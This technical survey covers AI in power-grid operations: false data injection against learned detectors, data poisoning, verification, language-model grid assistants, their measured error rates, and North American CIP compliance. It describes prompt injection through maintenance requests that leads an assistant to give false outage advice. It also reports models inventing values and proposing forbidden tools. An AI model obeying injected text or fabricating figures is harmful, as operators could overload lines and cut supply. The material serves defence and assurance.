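Researchers also train neural networks to recognise false data that passes the residual test. An attacker then has to fool the network and still pass that test. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, explain that attack methods from image recognition do poorly here because grid readings have to agree with one another, whereas an attacker can change the pixels of a picture independently. In the experiment they describe, the residual exceeded the threshold before the change was large enough to fool the network often.

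The attacker can get around this by restricting the extra change to the form *Hc* as well. In the triangle, false readings of 0.4, 0.12 and 0.28 are as consistent as 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so the attacker can try many combinations until one gets past the network. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes attacks of this kind that use only the meters the attacker already controls. But according to Zografopoulos and colleagues, the changes that fool the detector more often also tend to weaken the original attack. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even when it fails to raise an alarm.

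Language-model assistants have an additional weakness, prompt injection, in which the misleading input is text.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering the data from which a model learns. The attacker may have left long before the model gives its first wrong answer.

Suppose a TSO trains a classifier on 1,000 archived hours from the two-line grid, where any transfer above 100 MW violates the N-1 criterion. Only ten of those hours exceed that limit. If an attacker relabels these ten as secure, the classifier has no examples of insecure hours and may learn to label every hour secure. A test on other hours from the same altered archive would show no errors. Even on clean data with the same mix of hours, the classifier would be 99% accurate while missing every insecure hour. Insecure hours are rare on a well-run grid, so a few altered records can have a large effect.

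Zografopoulos and colleagues list poisoning among the risks of learned components, but none of the experiments above measured it. The risk probably depends on how a TSO retrains its tools. If it retrains every month on archived measurements, an undetected false data injection in March becomes training data in April. Recalculating the labels with a power-flow program would correct the ten labels in the example, but it would not help if the archived flows were false too. The TSO can check for both problems before putting a retrained model into service by testing it on a fixed set of cases that is stored separately from the archive and includes many insecure states.

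### What formal verification proves

A search like Parker's can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification is an attempt to prove a limit on a neural network's output for every input in a stated range.

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is either on or off, and once these states are fixed, the whole network is linear. A verifier represents each state by a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses an optimisation solver to find the worst output over the whole input range. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies this method to networks that propose generator settings. If the worst violation of a limit is zero, the network is proven to respect that limit for every input in the range. If it is above zero, the TSO knows how large a violation can be.

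The problem is hard because each added unit doubles the number of possible combinations of settings. Ten units have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports that exact methods usually work only on moderately sized neural networks that have already been trained, and only with linear limits. Adding the non-linear AC equations often makes the problem unsolvable in practice.

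Faster methods calculate an upper bound on the worst case instead of its exact value. For example, the output of a network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 2. A quick method that looks at the two units separately finds that the first can reach 2 and the second can be 0, so it reports an upper bound of 2. If the limit is 1.5, the network is safe but the quick method cannot prove it. Better bounding methods, such as CROWN, take more account of how the units depend on each other. Developers can also use such bounds during training to reduce the worst case.

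For larger grids, researchers use sampling instead of formal proof. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) verifies its network formally on small systems but tests it with many samples on medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with system size. It argues that success in both makes validity on the medium-sized systems almost certain. This argument does not prove validity on those systems, though it may be reasonable engineering judgement.

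Even a complete proof covers only the neural network and the stated inputs. Suppose a verifier proves that no error of up to 2% in any reading can flip a classifier's label. The false data in the triangle raised one reading from 0.3 to 0.4, well outside that range, and still passed the residual test. The classifier would then correctly label the grid state described by the false data rather than the actual state. The TSO would also have to repeat the proof after each retraining because the parameters would change.

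### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

The best-known attacks on a real grid were much less subtle. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies, intruders took control of operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers in dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The intruders also damaged remote-control equipment, so staff had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within hours, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for much longer.

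A year later, malware sent commands to breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour, until staff restored it by manual switching.

Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the two attacks as evidence that coordinated intrusions can cause physical outages. The attacks also support critics who doubt the threat of false data injection, since intruders who could open breakers directly had no need to deceive a state estimator. An advisory-only design would have made no difference in either attack, because the commands did not come from an advisory tool. But the attacks are weak evidence that nobody will try false data, because a successful false data attack might look like an operator's mistake or a faulty meter, whereas a blackout is obvious.

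Manual operation worked in Ukraine partly because the failure was obvious. Some operators saw their cursors move while they were not touching the mouse. Crews at the substations could also see the position of each breaker, so the control centre did not have to rely on its own displays. A TSO whose measurements are under attack likewise needs a reason to suspect the data and people who can check it on site. Switching off the AI adviser is not enough, because the conventional contingency analysis uses the same false readings.

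A TSO that has automated many substations and reduced its field staff may find this kind of fallback slow. It should therefore practise the fallback with data that looks normal, having staff read selected meters on site and report them by phone. Until staff have confirmed the readings, operators can protect the grid by lowering transfers. In the two-line example, an operator who sees 90 MW but doubts the meters could lower the transfer until staff at the power station and in the town confirm that the real figure is below 100 MW.

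### Defences and what they assume

A TSO can protect a meter by encrypting or authenticating its readings, which prevents an attacker from altering them on the way to the control centre. To rule out every attack of the form *a* = *Hc*, the TSO has to protect enough meters to determine the whole state without the others, which means at least as many meters as there are state variables. In the triangle, two of the three meters are enough. In the 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, it would take at least 300. Chu and colleagues suggest protecting only the meters around the lines that an attack could overload, which would be cheaper. Both approaches assume that the attacker has not broken into the meter itself or into the computer that receives its readings.

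**Independent sensors.** Phasor measurement units measure voltage angles directly, using satellite time to synchronise their readings. If one at the first substation in the triangle reported the true angle of 0.3, the false readings of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 would leave a residual of about 0.077. The defence fails if the new sensor sends its data over the same compromised link. It also depends on a genuine time signal. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that false satellite signals have corrupted measured angles in experiments.

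A power-flow check that uses the false readings gives no protection, but comparing the readings with a demand forecast can help, because the attacks in Chu and colleagues' simulations made demand appear to move by 10% or 20%. An attacker could stay closer to the forecast, but would then have to control more meters for the same effect. The forecast must come from a separate source, and its error must usually be smaller than the shift it is meant to reveal. Operators can also leave a larger margin below each line's limit, which helps even when an attack goes undetected but reduces usable capacity every day.

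**Detection of unfamiliar inputs.** A program can warn operators when a grid state looks unlike the training data. This helps when the cause is accidental, such as a new solar park missing from that data, but it is much weaker against false data injection, because an attacker can imitate an ordinary grid state. Detectors also raise false alarms. One that runs every five minutes and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time will produce about 105 a year, while a TSO might go decades without a real attack. Changes on the grid make this worse, because they can make detectors trained on past data unreliable.

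**Moving targets.** The TSO can change the reactance of some lines slightly and unpredictably, so that the attacker's copy of *H* is out of date. Zografopoulos and colleagues consider this promising against attackers who study the system for a long time, and describe designs that combine it with several detection models that vote. But a small change can have a modest effect. If the TSO raises the reactance of the third line in the triangle by 10%, the old attack leaves a residual of only about 0.006, a tenth of what a single false reading produced, and ordinary meter noise could hide it. Larger changes are easier to detect but disturb the flows more and cost more. The EMS must also use the new reactance immediately, or the TSO's own model will contain errors.

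**Network separation.** Keeping the control network apart from office computers and the internet makes it harder for an intruder to reach the meters' data or the breakers. Mandatory security standards in North America require much of this separation. The 2015 intruders in Ukraine used stolen passwords to get from the office networks into the control systems, so the protection depends on how secure the remote access between networks is. An AI adviser that needs weather data, software updates or a supplier's cloud service can weaken the separation further. If the tool is advisory-only, a TSO can use a gateway that physically allows data to flow only from the EMS to the adviser. An intruder who takes over the adviser then cannot use that connection to send commands to the grid, but can still show the operator a false recommendation.

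## Language-model assistants and the tools they call

False measurements can mislead any decision-support tool that relies on the energy management system (EMS). An assistant built on a language model can also be misled by the text it reads, such as procedures, alarm messages, maintenance requests and the operator's questions. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so it can write a fluent answer even when it lacks the facts.

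Developers of grid assistants therefore tend to limit the model to interpreting the question and picking a tool, such as a power-flow program, to calculate the answer. The calculation may then be sound, but the model still decides what to calculate and how to describe the result.

### The design of eGridGPT

eGridGPT comes from NLR, formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, present it partly as a way to cope with paperwork. The North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages. With regional and company procedures added, an operator may have to search several thousand pages during an emergency.

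The language model runs on the utility's own computers without access to a public network, so the design uses only downloadable open models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Confidential grid data stays on site, and the assistant keeps working when the internet connection fails. The drawback is that these models are usually smaller than those behind the best cloud services.

Developers train the model on general power engineering, then on standards and operating procedures, and finally on the utility's own records. For the last step, Choi and colleagues also suggest retrieval, in which a program searches a document store for passages that match the question and adds them to the text the model receives. Retrieval is easier to assure than training because the operator can read the passage and the TSO can withdraw an old procedure by deleting a file, whereas a model that learned the old wording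 may keep repeating it.

A digital twin, a simulation model of the grid that receives current measurements, tests each proposal before an operator sees it. In the two-line example, where 120 MW flows to the town, the language model might propose cutting the transfer by 10 MW. The twin would simulate the loss of a line at 110 MW and discard the proposal because the other line would be overloaded. A cut of 20 MW would pass. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and have the twin simulate the options again. Another filter removes any options that could cause a major outage. The operator chooses among the rest, and eGridGPT cannot carry out any of them.

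The twin does the same job as the separate power-flow check in GridOptions and has the same weaknesses. It also cannot check claims about what documents say. If the assistant tells the operator that a line may run at 120% of its rating for 30 minutes when the current procedure allows only 15, simulating the flows will not reveal the mistake.

### What NLR has built

Much of this design is still a plan. Choi and colleagues call eGridGPT a concept, and no one appears to have published a test of the whole sequence from question to simulated recommendation.

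| Part of the design | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Grid simulator | Built, with a detailed model of the western North American grid |
| Matching equipment names between two grid models | One trial with Mistral 7B, without an error rate |
| Connection to control-room applications | A proof of concept in April 2025 |
| Alarm assistant (SEA-IT) | A dashboard with a model running on site |
| Operator certification exam as a benchmark | No published score |
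| Simulated recommendations for a live control room | A described workflow |

The simulator is the most developed part. It runs on a commercial EMS, covers 8,387 substations in the west and can replay years of recorded operation (Choi, Jain and colleagues, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, 2024). NLR could use it to replay past incidents and score the assistant's advice.

The trial with Mistral 7B addressed an office task, matching the different names that control rooms and planning departments often use for the same equipment. Staff can take weeks to do this, while Mistral 7B produced its matches within a minute. To check them, Choi and colleagues simulated one event with the matched grid model and with the original EMS model. The flow on one major path and the frequency at one substation were very similar in both simulations. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because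 the matching could confuse two small substations elsewhere without much effect on either result.

The link to control-room software was still labelled a proof of concept when Choi (2025) presented it to the industry in *AVEVA PI System + AI*. Under NLR's 2024 plan for the link, a coordinating program called the orchestrator would write Python code to fetch files and start a stability study. If the study showed cascading outages, the orchestrator would write more code to test changes in generation or switching. This approach is flexible but hard to assure, because nobody has tested the new code before it runs and the code can do anything its user account permits.

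The alarm assistant in Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to restart a data link, whether to rerun a power flow and whether to redispatch generation. Rerunning a power flow is harmless, but redispatching generation changes the grid. If all three prompts look alike, an operator who has just approved two harmless steps may approve the third too quickly. For redispatch, a safer interface would show the generators and megawatts involved and ask for confirmation on a separate screen.

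Kroposki lists full automation of the digital twin and the orchestrator as the next step. Full automation may mean only that simulations start automatically, since *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) leaves the final decision to the operator.

### Simulators behind a standard interface

RTE, the French TSO, has taken a more restrictive approach than letting a language model write code on demand. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a server that connects language models to RTE's simulation software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to programs and data. The server offers 34 tools, each for a recognisable task such as loading a network, running a load flow or testing the N-1 criterion.

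Most MCP servers treat each call as independent, which does not suit grid studies. If an engineer removes a line and then asks for the flows, a server that does not save the change will return flows for the intact grid. RTE's server therefore keeps the modified network in memory for the whole session. But a line removed for an earlier what-if question may then still be missing when the engineer asks about the present grid. Listing the lines out of service beside every result would make both errors visible.

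A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the server filters and summarises large results before the model receives them, and keeps the details available on request. A mistake in the filter could hide a violation from both the model and the user, so engineers need to test the filter separately.

Picault and Goubet also propose dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, the user approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations. The user can catch a wrong assumption before the simulations start. But Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) that small errors can spread from one agent to the next. If each of five steps succeeds 97% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole study succeeds only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A reviewing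 agent may not help much if it uses the same language model as the others and makes the same mistakes.

In early tests, an RTE agent completed N-1 studies on standard test grids and on grids of realistic size. Picault and Goubet have not yet published error rates. They are targeting studies by engineers and trainees, who have more time to question a result than an operator does during an emergency.

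### Rules and physics at PNNL

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) began with an assistant, ChatGrid, which turns questions into pictures of the grid. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that ChatGrid used synthetic data to protect real grid information. This was sensible, but it left open how the assistant would handle the gaps and conflicting names in real records.

PNNL's newer work with Amazon uses neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit knowledge and rules. According to the trade site AZoM, the partners hope this will reduce hallucinations and help operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. A useful rule would be that the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it. The program could then reject a model's answer that had 120 MW entering and 90 MW leaving. However, it would accept an answer that gave the flows for the wrong day, because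 those would balance too.

The partners plan to test these tools in a hybrid-cloud environment at PNNL. Using them in a control room could be harder because utilities avoid cloud services, which Choi lists among the hurdles to adoption. He also notes that confidentiality agreements keep most grid data out of AI training.

### The closest case to live use

There appears to be no public confirmation that a North American TSO relies on a language-model assistant in live control-room operation. The closest case is Genie, the outage-management assistant that the software company OATI built for CAISO, the Californian TSO.

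Genie may search past requests and operating procedures, flag anomalies, identify which parts of the grid an outage would affect, and recommend next steps. For example, an operator could ask which maintenance requests might limit the lines between California and Oregon the next day. CAISO describes the suggestions as advisory and leaves the final decision to operators.

Genie consists of separate agents for tasks such as extracting keywords, finding similar outages and writing nightly summaries. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that operators were testing four agents one at a time in July 2025, and that OATI aimed to integrate them into CAISO's outage software by December. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* is an advertisement for a 2026 conference session. It describes the project as a leap into grid operations but is not evidence of daily use.

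Testing the agents separately is good practice because it shows which one made a mistake. CAISO's first measure of success, the time operators take to review an outage, is less useful for assurance. If Genie reduces hundreds of documents to the three most relevant, and a fourth contains a restriction on the same line, the operator will finish sooner but miss the restriction. CAISO would also need to count such omissions, for example by having experienced staff review a sample of requests without Genie.

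### One request from question to answer

Suppose an operator asks, "Will the two lines to the town be secure at four?" The forecast for 16:00 is 120 MW, so the correct answer is no. The table shows five ways the assistant could mislead the operator.

| Failure | Example | How to make it visible |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | The model takes "four" to mean 04:00, when the transfer is only 70 MW | State the date and time in the answer |
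| Outdated procedure | Retrieval finds an old document that allows 130 MW on one line for a short time | Show the version and its expiry date |
| Wrong tool argument | The model asks the simulator to remove a different line | Name the line that the simulator removed |
| Correct result misreported | The simulator finds an overload of 20%, and the model writes that the line is loaded to 20% | Copy the result from the simulator |
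| Invented citation | The model supports its answer with a section that does not exist | Link each citation to the passage |

The simulator works correctly in all five cases. When the model gives it the wrong hour or line, the simulator's result is correct for that input but doesn't answer the original question.

An assistant that retrieves procedures can still use an outdated one, because two versions may differ by a single number and a similarity search can easily rank the old one first. The document store therefore needs to exclude expired versions before the search begins. The operator also has to read the passage an answer links to, since it may not support the answer even if the link works.

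### Measured error rates

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) measured how often such errors occur. They built an assistant for a 35-bus, 46-line model of the Greek transmission grid and tested it on 118 tasks. Sixty-two tasks were routine requests for data or simulations, and the rest covered approvals, bad requests, missing data, software failures and attacks.

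They ran every task three times with each of four language models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correct tool and main inputs | Routine tasks completed | Unreadable output, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 96.8% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.7% | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| Command-R 35B | 94.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

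The smallest of the four models did best, but the ranking is not fair because Mylonas and colleagues had developed the assistant's instructions using that model. All four are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Larger models might do better, though a TSO would have to measure that on its own tasks.

In a longer test with Mistral-Nemo, 11 of 310 routine runs used the wrong tool or inputs. Five retrieved the wrong data series, such as solar instead of wind. Three used the wrong hour, two the wrong date, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. At this 3.5% error rate, asking 20 questions a day would produce a wrong reading about every day and a half.

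All the numbers in those 11 answers came from real tool results, which makes the errors harder to spot. But each answer labelled its data series, time and source, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to use a simulated control room to test whether operators notice such errors.

The tasks were fairly uniform. Templates generated the requests, and all 12 multi-step tasks used the same sequence of two tools. Real questions are messier, so error rates in service could be higher. The grid simulation was also rough because it divided total demand equally among the model's 20 loads. A number that matches the simulator's output exactly can still be far from the flow on the real line.

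### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it should work on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text into a document or message that the assistant will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Running the model on site does not prevent this, because the text can arrive in an ordinary email, equipment description or maintenance request. Genie, for instance, reads free-form notes attached to requests from other companies.

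Read-only access limits the damage hidden text can cause, because the assistant cannot open a breaker or change a generator's output if it has no tool for that. But the operator can do both and reads the assistant's advice, so an attacker can still cause harm through the operator without any access to the controls. Suppose a company asks to take one of the two lines out of service, and hidden text leads the assistant to report that the outage will affect nothing else. If the operator believes this and approves the request, the remaining line will carry 120 MW and overload.

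Mylonas and colleagues included 14 attack tasks in their tests and ran each five times with Mistral-Nemo. The model proposed a forbidden tool 15 times, and a program outside the model blocked every attempt. This is good evidence that the block works, but weaker evidence of protection against false advice. Only one task hid instructions in data that a tool returned, and the scoring focused on forbidden actions and corrupted values, so a misleading sentence could have passed.

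Mylonas and colleagues also cite NRT-Bench, a set of attacks on language models that operate a simulated nuclear plant. Added safeguards helped some models more than others, so a TSO should not rely on a model's ability to recognise malicious text. It can run the contingency analysis for every outage request, regardless of the assistant's summary, and show the result beside that summary. It can also insert harmless instructions in test documents and count how often they change the assistant's advice.

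### Requirements for a control-room assistant

**Fixed tool permissions.** A program outside the language model should hold the list of permitted tools and check every call. In the Greek system, this program rejects unknown tools and invalid inputs, and stops after five steps. Three of the nine tools need the operator's approval. Each approval covers one call with specific inputs and expires after five minutes by default. Permissions should also depend on the user's role. Picault and Goubet, for example, would deny operations staff the tools that change the grid's structure.

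In tests without this program and its other safeguards, Mistral-Nemo ran the restricted tools without approval in all 45 runs that required it. With the program in place, no model broke the rules on permitted tools, steps or approval in 1,416 runs. Those runs repeated the same 118 tasks. Counting each task once, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 2.5%; counting every run separately would lower that bound to about 0.2%. Because ordinary code enforces these rules, carefully reviewing or formally verifying that code would add more confidence than repeating the tests.

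The approval results provide little evidence about dangerous commands, since the three restricted tools only start simulations or forecasts. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. A test program acted as the operator, so the study cannot show whether a person would have noticed.

**Numbers taken from solvers.** The Greek system gives the model results with labels such as F1 and F2. The model writes a label, and the program replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the tool's result. This would prevent the confusion between an overload of 20% and a loading of 20%, as long as the label includes the quantity's name.

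When Mylonas and colleagues removed all these controls, only 107 of 273 answers were free of unsupported numbers, and the model made up values in all 30 runs with missing data. When they removed only the result summaries and the final number check, unsupported numbers appeared in only 9 of 132 runs. Neither version of the system fully controls the words around the numbers. A statement such as "No action is needed" contains no digits for a number check to test, so an assistant should show the simulator's list of violations beside it.

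**Traceable sources and logs.** Every answer should identify the tool used, its inputs, the time of the data and the version of any procedure cited. The log should record the same details, the operator's approvals and the version of the language model. The TSO also needs the model version to control updates. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering. They also distinguish testable evidence from explanations that merely rationalise an outcome, so a model's account of its reasoning cannot replace a record of its tool calls. RTE's server can export a study as a Python script, so an engineer can repeat the calculation without the language model.

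The Greek system refuses to answer from a time series if more than half of the expected readings are missing. It also reports a failed simulation as unavailable instead of as zero violations, so that operators don't mistake a failed run for a safe result. But half is a low threshold for some questions, such as what the day's maximum was. A series with 13 of 24 hourly readings passes even if the evening peak is missing. The system warns that the data are incomplete, but refusing to answer would be safer in that case.

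A forecast can also be complete, with all 24 hours present, and still be a day old. The assistant therefore needs the same limits on data age as any other adviser. Past the limit, it should refuse to answer and name the missing data and the time of the last update.

With one user, the Greek assistant typically answered in about two seconds. With eight simultaneous users, the median response time rose to 6.9 seconds, one request in 20 took longer than 11.8 seconds, and two of 120 requests timed out. Operators are most likely to ask questions at the same time during an emergency, so the TSO should test the assistant under that load and give operators a way to work without it.

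Operators can get the same results from the ordinary dashboard in five to eight steps, provided they stay in practice. A simpler program could also take over part of the job. Mylonas and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed rules that select a tool by keyword. This version completed 77% of the routine tasks, compared with 92.5% for Mistral-Nemo. It failed all the multi-step tasks and confused wind with solar in two requests, but it would keep working if the language model's server went down.

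## North American rules and the 15-minute test

North America's mandatory grid standards have no separate rules for AI. An AI adviser comes under the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the same cybersecurity rules that cover any other control-room computer. NERC writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States, where about 1,673 organisations must comply (FERC, 2026). How many of the duties apply to a tool depends mainly on whether its failure could harm the grid within 15 minutes.

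### What counts as a BES Cyber Asset

Under the 15-minute test in NERC's glossary, a programmable device is a Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect equipment that reliable operation of the BES depends on. The BES is roughly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above plus the larger power stations. The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do what it should, or does it wrongly.

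Each TSO classifies its own devices, and auditors check the result later. The TSO groups BES Cyber Assets into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact. Most systems are rated low and so face fewer requirements, as FERC notes in its rule on low-impact systems. However, those in a large TSO's main control centre are normally rated high or medium.

Because the definition includes misuse, a TSO must consider what an intruder could do with a working adviser, as well as what would happen if the adviser became unavailable. The TSO must also disregard redundancy, so a second server running the same adviser does not take the first one out of scope.

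The definition does not exempt devices whose output goes to a human. The guidance published with CIP-002, the classification standard, lists alarms and contingency analysis among the functions a TSO should consider, although both only inform people.

The result of the 15-minute test can depend on the state of the grid. While FirstEnergy's alarms were frozen in 2003, 26 minutes passed between the first and second line losses, but less than ten between the second and third. A TSO that considers only normal grid conditions can therefore misclassify a tool.

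### Three tools

| Tool | If the tool is lost | If the tool misleads the operator | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead switching planner | Operators have the evening to plan another way | They can retest the plan before switching | Usually outside the definition |
| Real-time switching adviser | Operators use contingency analysis, perhaps too slowly | A harmful action can overload a line in minutes | Usually inside |
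| Text assistant | Operators look up the procedure themselves | The harm depends on the question | Depends on permitted use |

GridOptions, a Dutch day-ahead planner, is not subject to CIP. Suppose an intruder alters the results of a similar planner in North America at 20:00, and at 07:00 the operator carries out the altered plan and overloads a line. The TSO could argue that the tool went wrong eleven hours before the harm. An auditor could reply that the false plan was still on the screen at 07:00, when the operator relied on it. The TSO has the better case if its operators always retest a plan in the EMS before switching, because they then no longer rely on the planner in the last 15 minutes.

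A real-time adviser more clearly meets the 15-minute test. In the two-line example, suppose one line fails at 15:00 and the other, now carrying 120 MW, will trip at 15:12. An intruder makes the adviser recommend a switching action that does not relieve the overload. If the operator follows the recommendation and waits for it to work, the town loses its supply within the 15 minutes.

The TSO might answer that the operator *could* refuse, and that the definition covers only devices whose misuse *would* harm the grid. This argument is reasonable if the operator has an independent display and enough time to check the advice against it. It is weak if the TSO bought the adviser because operators cannot work out such actions quickly enough themselves. The strength of the case for leaving an advisory-only tool out of scope therefore depends on how operators use it. Conversely, a program that files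 next week's maintenance schedule would normally fall outside the definition, even if it does so without human approval.

A text assistant's class can change from one question to the next. If an operator asks which maintenance requests affect a line tomorrow, someone has hours to correct a wrong answer. But if one of the two lines has just failed and the operator asks how long the other may carry 120 MW, a wrong answer can lead to a trip within minutes. A TSO that classifies the assistant as an office tool should therefore forbid questions of the second kind and check the logs for them. If operators still ask them, the TSO has to reclassify the assistant or block it at the control desk.

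A tool outside the definition can still be subject to requirements because of the network it is on. If the TSO installs the day-ahead planner on the same protected network as the EMS, the planner becomes a Protected Cyber Asset, and many of the same requirements apply because an intruder could use it to reach the EMS. The TSO can often limit these requirements most cheaply by putting the planner on another network and sending it the data it needs.

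### Duties for a tool in scope

The table lists the duties that matter most for an AI adviser in a high-impact or medium-impact control centre. The last column is an interpretation, because the standards do not mention AI.

| Standard | Main duty | What to include for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | Control traffic across the network perimeter | Weather feeds, data exports and the supplier's remote support |
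| CIP-004 | Vet and train staff, and authorise access | Everyone who can change the model or its instructions |
| CIP-007 | Install security patches and log security events | The open-source libraries that the model runs on |
| CIP-010 | Record a baseline configuration and control changes to it | The model file as well as the program |
| CIP-009 | Keep and test recovery plans | A copy of the last model that passed the TSO's tests |
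| CIP-013 | Manage suppliers' security risks | Advance notice of model updates |
| CIP-011 | Protect information about the control systems | Questions and documents sent to a language model |

The perimeter rules address the risk that an intruder takes over the adviser. TSOs already require multi-factor authentication, a login with a second proof of identity, for interactive remote access to high-impact and medium-impact systems. From October 2028, CIP-015 will also require them to monitor traffic inside the perimeter, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). An assistant with a fixed list of tools, like the one at RTE, should be easier to monitor than one that writes new code for each question, because staff can more easily learn what its normal traffic looks like.

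The AI tool may end up better protected than the data it receives. CIP-012, the communications standard, covers only links between control centres. NERC (2026) warns in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* that readings from substations and power stations often travel over telephone companies' networks, using protocols that often lack encryption and integrity checks. An attacker on such a network could alter measurements without breaking into the control centre. NERC recommends extending the protection to these links, and a study to prepare the change was due to start in June 2026 (Buchanan, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*).

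CIP-009 requires a TSO to test at least every 15 months that its recovery plan can restore its systems. It does not require operators to show that they can run the grid while the adviser is down, though separate reliability standards cover the loss of a whole control centre. A restored backup may contain an older model than the one in use before the failure. The adviser would then work normally but give different advice, so the plan should specify which model version to restore and how to confirm it.

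None of these duties requires a TSO to check whether the advice is sound. A TSO could comply with all of them and still use a tool that wrongly reports a 120 MW transfer as secure.

### Patching after AI-assisted flaw discovery

CIP-007 requires a TSO to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. If a patch is released the day after a check, the TSO can therefore take about 70 days to install it and still comply, or longer if it has such a plan.

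AI has made this schedule look slow. In April 2026 the trade magazine POWER reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls. The model had also combined several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest because it sells security products, puts the fastest AI-assisted attacks at 25 minutes from first access to stolen data.

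These findings did not come from grid software, and a flaw in an EMS is harder to exploit when the EMS has no direct connection to the internet. But the same capability lets defenders find flaws sooner, which means more patches. If testing a patch takes four hours of staff time, ten patches a month take 40 hours and 50 take 200, which is more than one full-time engineer can provide. AI can help suppliers write fixes faster, but the fixes still need to be tested on a system that operators are using.

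An AI adviser adds to this workload because it typically runs on many open-source libraries. If the TSO can disconnect the adviser without affecting operations, it can do so while testing an urgent patch. Otherwise, operations have come to depend on the adviser, and it is better to learn this before an attack.

### The virtualisation rule

In March 2026, FERC approved new versions of 11 CIP standards in Order No. 919. The earlier versions suited programs tied to particular servers, but virtualisation lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The new versions add terms for virtual machines and the hardware they share, and revise 18 existing definitions, including that of a BES Cyber Asset. The new versions become mandatory on 1 July 2028 under FERC's timetable, and TSOs can adopt them from late November 2026.

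Virtualization helps with AI tools because a TSO can keep an adviser in its own virtual machine, test an update in a copy and switch back if the copy doesn't work properly. However, if both virtual machines run on one physical server, both are lost when that server fails, so the backup needs to be on different hardware to survive.

In 15 requirements, a TSO may omit a required control if it can show that the system is incapable of it. NERC gave the example of a sealed "black box" device with few settings, and proposed to let TSOs apply this exception themselves. FERC accepted that TSOs need exceptions but objected to the lack of oversight. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, including a duty to reduce the risk in another way. NERC must also collect reports from every organisation that uses the exception and send FERC an annual summary that does not identify them.

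A supplier's sealed AI product could raise the same issue if, for example, it cannot produce the security logs a requirement calls for. The reports would show how often TSOs accept such products. But the first annual summary is not due until mid-2029, a year after the new versions become mandatory, and TSOs are buying AI tools now.

### Cloud hosting

Many AI suppliers prefer to run their models in their own or a cloud provider's data centre. This is difficult for a tool in scope, because the TSO must document and control equipment that belongs to somebody else. The provider may move the tool between servers during the day, and the TSO cannot easily show who has access to each one. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that the original drafting team never considered systems outside a utility's premises.

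The virtualisation rule does not solve this. GE Vernova, which supplies grid software, asked FERC to address cloud hosting in the order, and FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding.

NERC has had a separate cloud project since 2023. According to WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services*, the drafting team first tried to adapt the existing standards and add one new standard, CIP-016. The adaptations became too numerous and CIP-016 would have been very large, so in August 2025 the team began work on a separate series for the cloud instead. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls this the "100-series" and describes it as a more flexible set of rules parallel to the existing ones. NERC has since made the project a high priority, but in the summer of 2026 it was still collecting informal comments.

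Until the new series is in force, a TSO that wants a cloud-hosted real-time adviser has a strong incentive to conclude that the adviser is out of scope. An auditor should look closely at that conclusion, particularly if the supplier advertises the product as essential in an emergency.

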